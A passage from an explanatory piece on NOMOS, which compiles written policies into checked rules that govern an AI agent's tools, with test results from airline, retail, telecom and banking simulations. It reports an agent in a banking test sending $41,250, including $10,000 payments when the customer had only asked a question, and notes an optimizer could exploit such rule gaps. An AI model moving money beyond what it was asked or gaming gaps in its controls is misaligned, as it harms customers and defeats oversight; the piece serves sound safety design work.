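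NOMOS starts from a written policy, so a company could use it after writing down the reasons behind its judge's verdicts. A language model proposes rules from a fixed vocabulary, and a program checks them before they control the agent's tools. These checks are deterministic and involve no proof about a world model. The program repaired or rejected 29 of 79 proposed rules for an airline and 7 of 53 for a retailer. One retail rule would have blocked every conversation because it required customers to be authenticated before the agent used any tool, including the tools that authenticate them.

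A rule can pass these checks and still be wrong. A telecom policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the compiler produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught this by replaying the rule on records of an agent working without it. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in runs where the agent completed its task. The invoice company could replay each proposed constraint on old payments and have a manager examine any payments it would have blocked.

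### New edges and lasting mistakes

Rules like these leave fewer decisions to a fallible judge. By the last round of the VEPA experiments, active rules decided 80% to 89% of events. In the airline test without NOMOS, 234 of the 353 change requests that reached the booking system broke the policy (66.3%), according to a separate set of handwritten rules. The compiled NOMOS rules blocked 226 requests, and 3 of the 116 they let through broke the policy (2.6%). Each decision took about three microseconds.

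But every new rule also leaves a gap. If the company blocks split payments that share a bill number, the agent may leave the number out. In a simulated banking test, NOMOS blocked every payment to an attacker's account. In 11 of 140 trials with one agent, however, money went to people the customer had paid before, which the policy allowed. These payments totaled $41,250, including four of $10,000 that the agent sent when the customer had only asked a question. There is no evidence that the agent was searching for a gap, but an optimizer could learn to use the same one.

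The company should therefore keep the judge behind any new constraint, so that the constraint can add false refusals but no false acceptances. A rule that exempts payments from review is riskier and needs stronger evidence, because it reduces coverage and removes the verdicts that might have exposed its mistakes. VEPA can set a stricter standard for "allow" rules than for "refuse" rules, though the experiments used the same standard for both.

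A rule based on a wrong verdict spreads the error from one case to every similar case until someone removes the rule. More examples don't necessarily help. If forged delivery notes fool the judge 13 times, the company has 13 verdicts that appear to support the same bad rule. Labels used to justify a rule should therefore come from people with better evidence than the judge had.

Independent checks can share a mistake too. The airline's policy barred changes to basic-economy flights but let customers upgrade their cabin. One compiled rule blocked both, as did a rule in the handwritten set that Yu and colleagues used for comparison. The handwritten set therefore matched all 228 of the compiled rules' refusals, including the wrong ones. A separate review of individual refusals exposed the error.

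Rules can also interfere with each other, and they get harder to manage as they accumulate, as in tax law. The NOMOS checks look for most problems one rule at a time, so two rules can each pass and still block each other. The company can limit these problems by giving every new constraint an expiry date, keeping the verdicts that justified it, and having managers review a random sample of the payments it stops. If the reviews show the constraint was a mistake, the company can remove it, prove the remaining constraints again if necessary, and publish a new statement.
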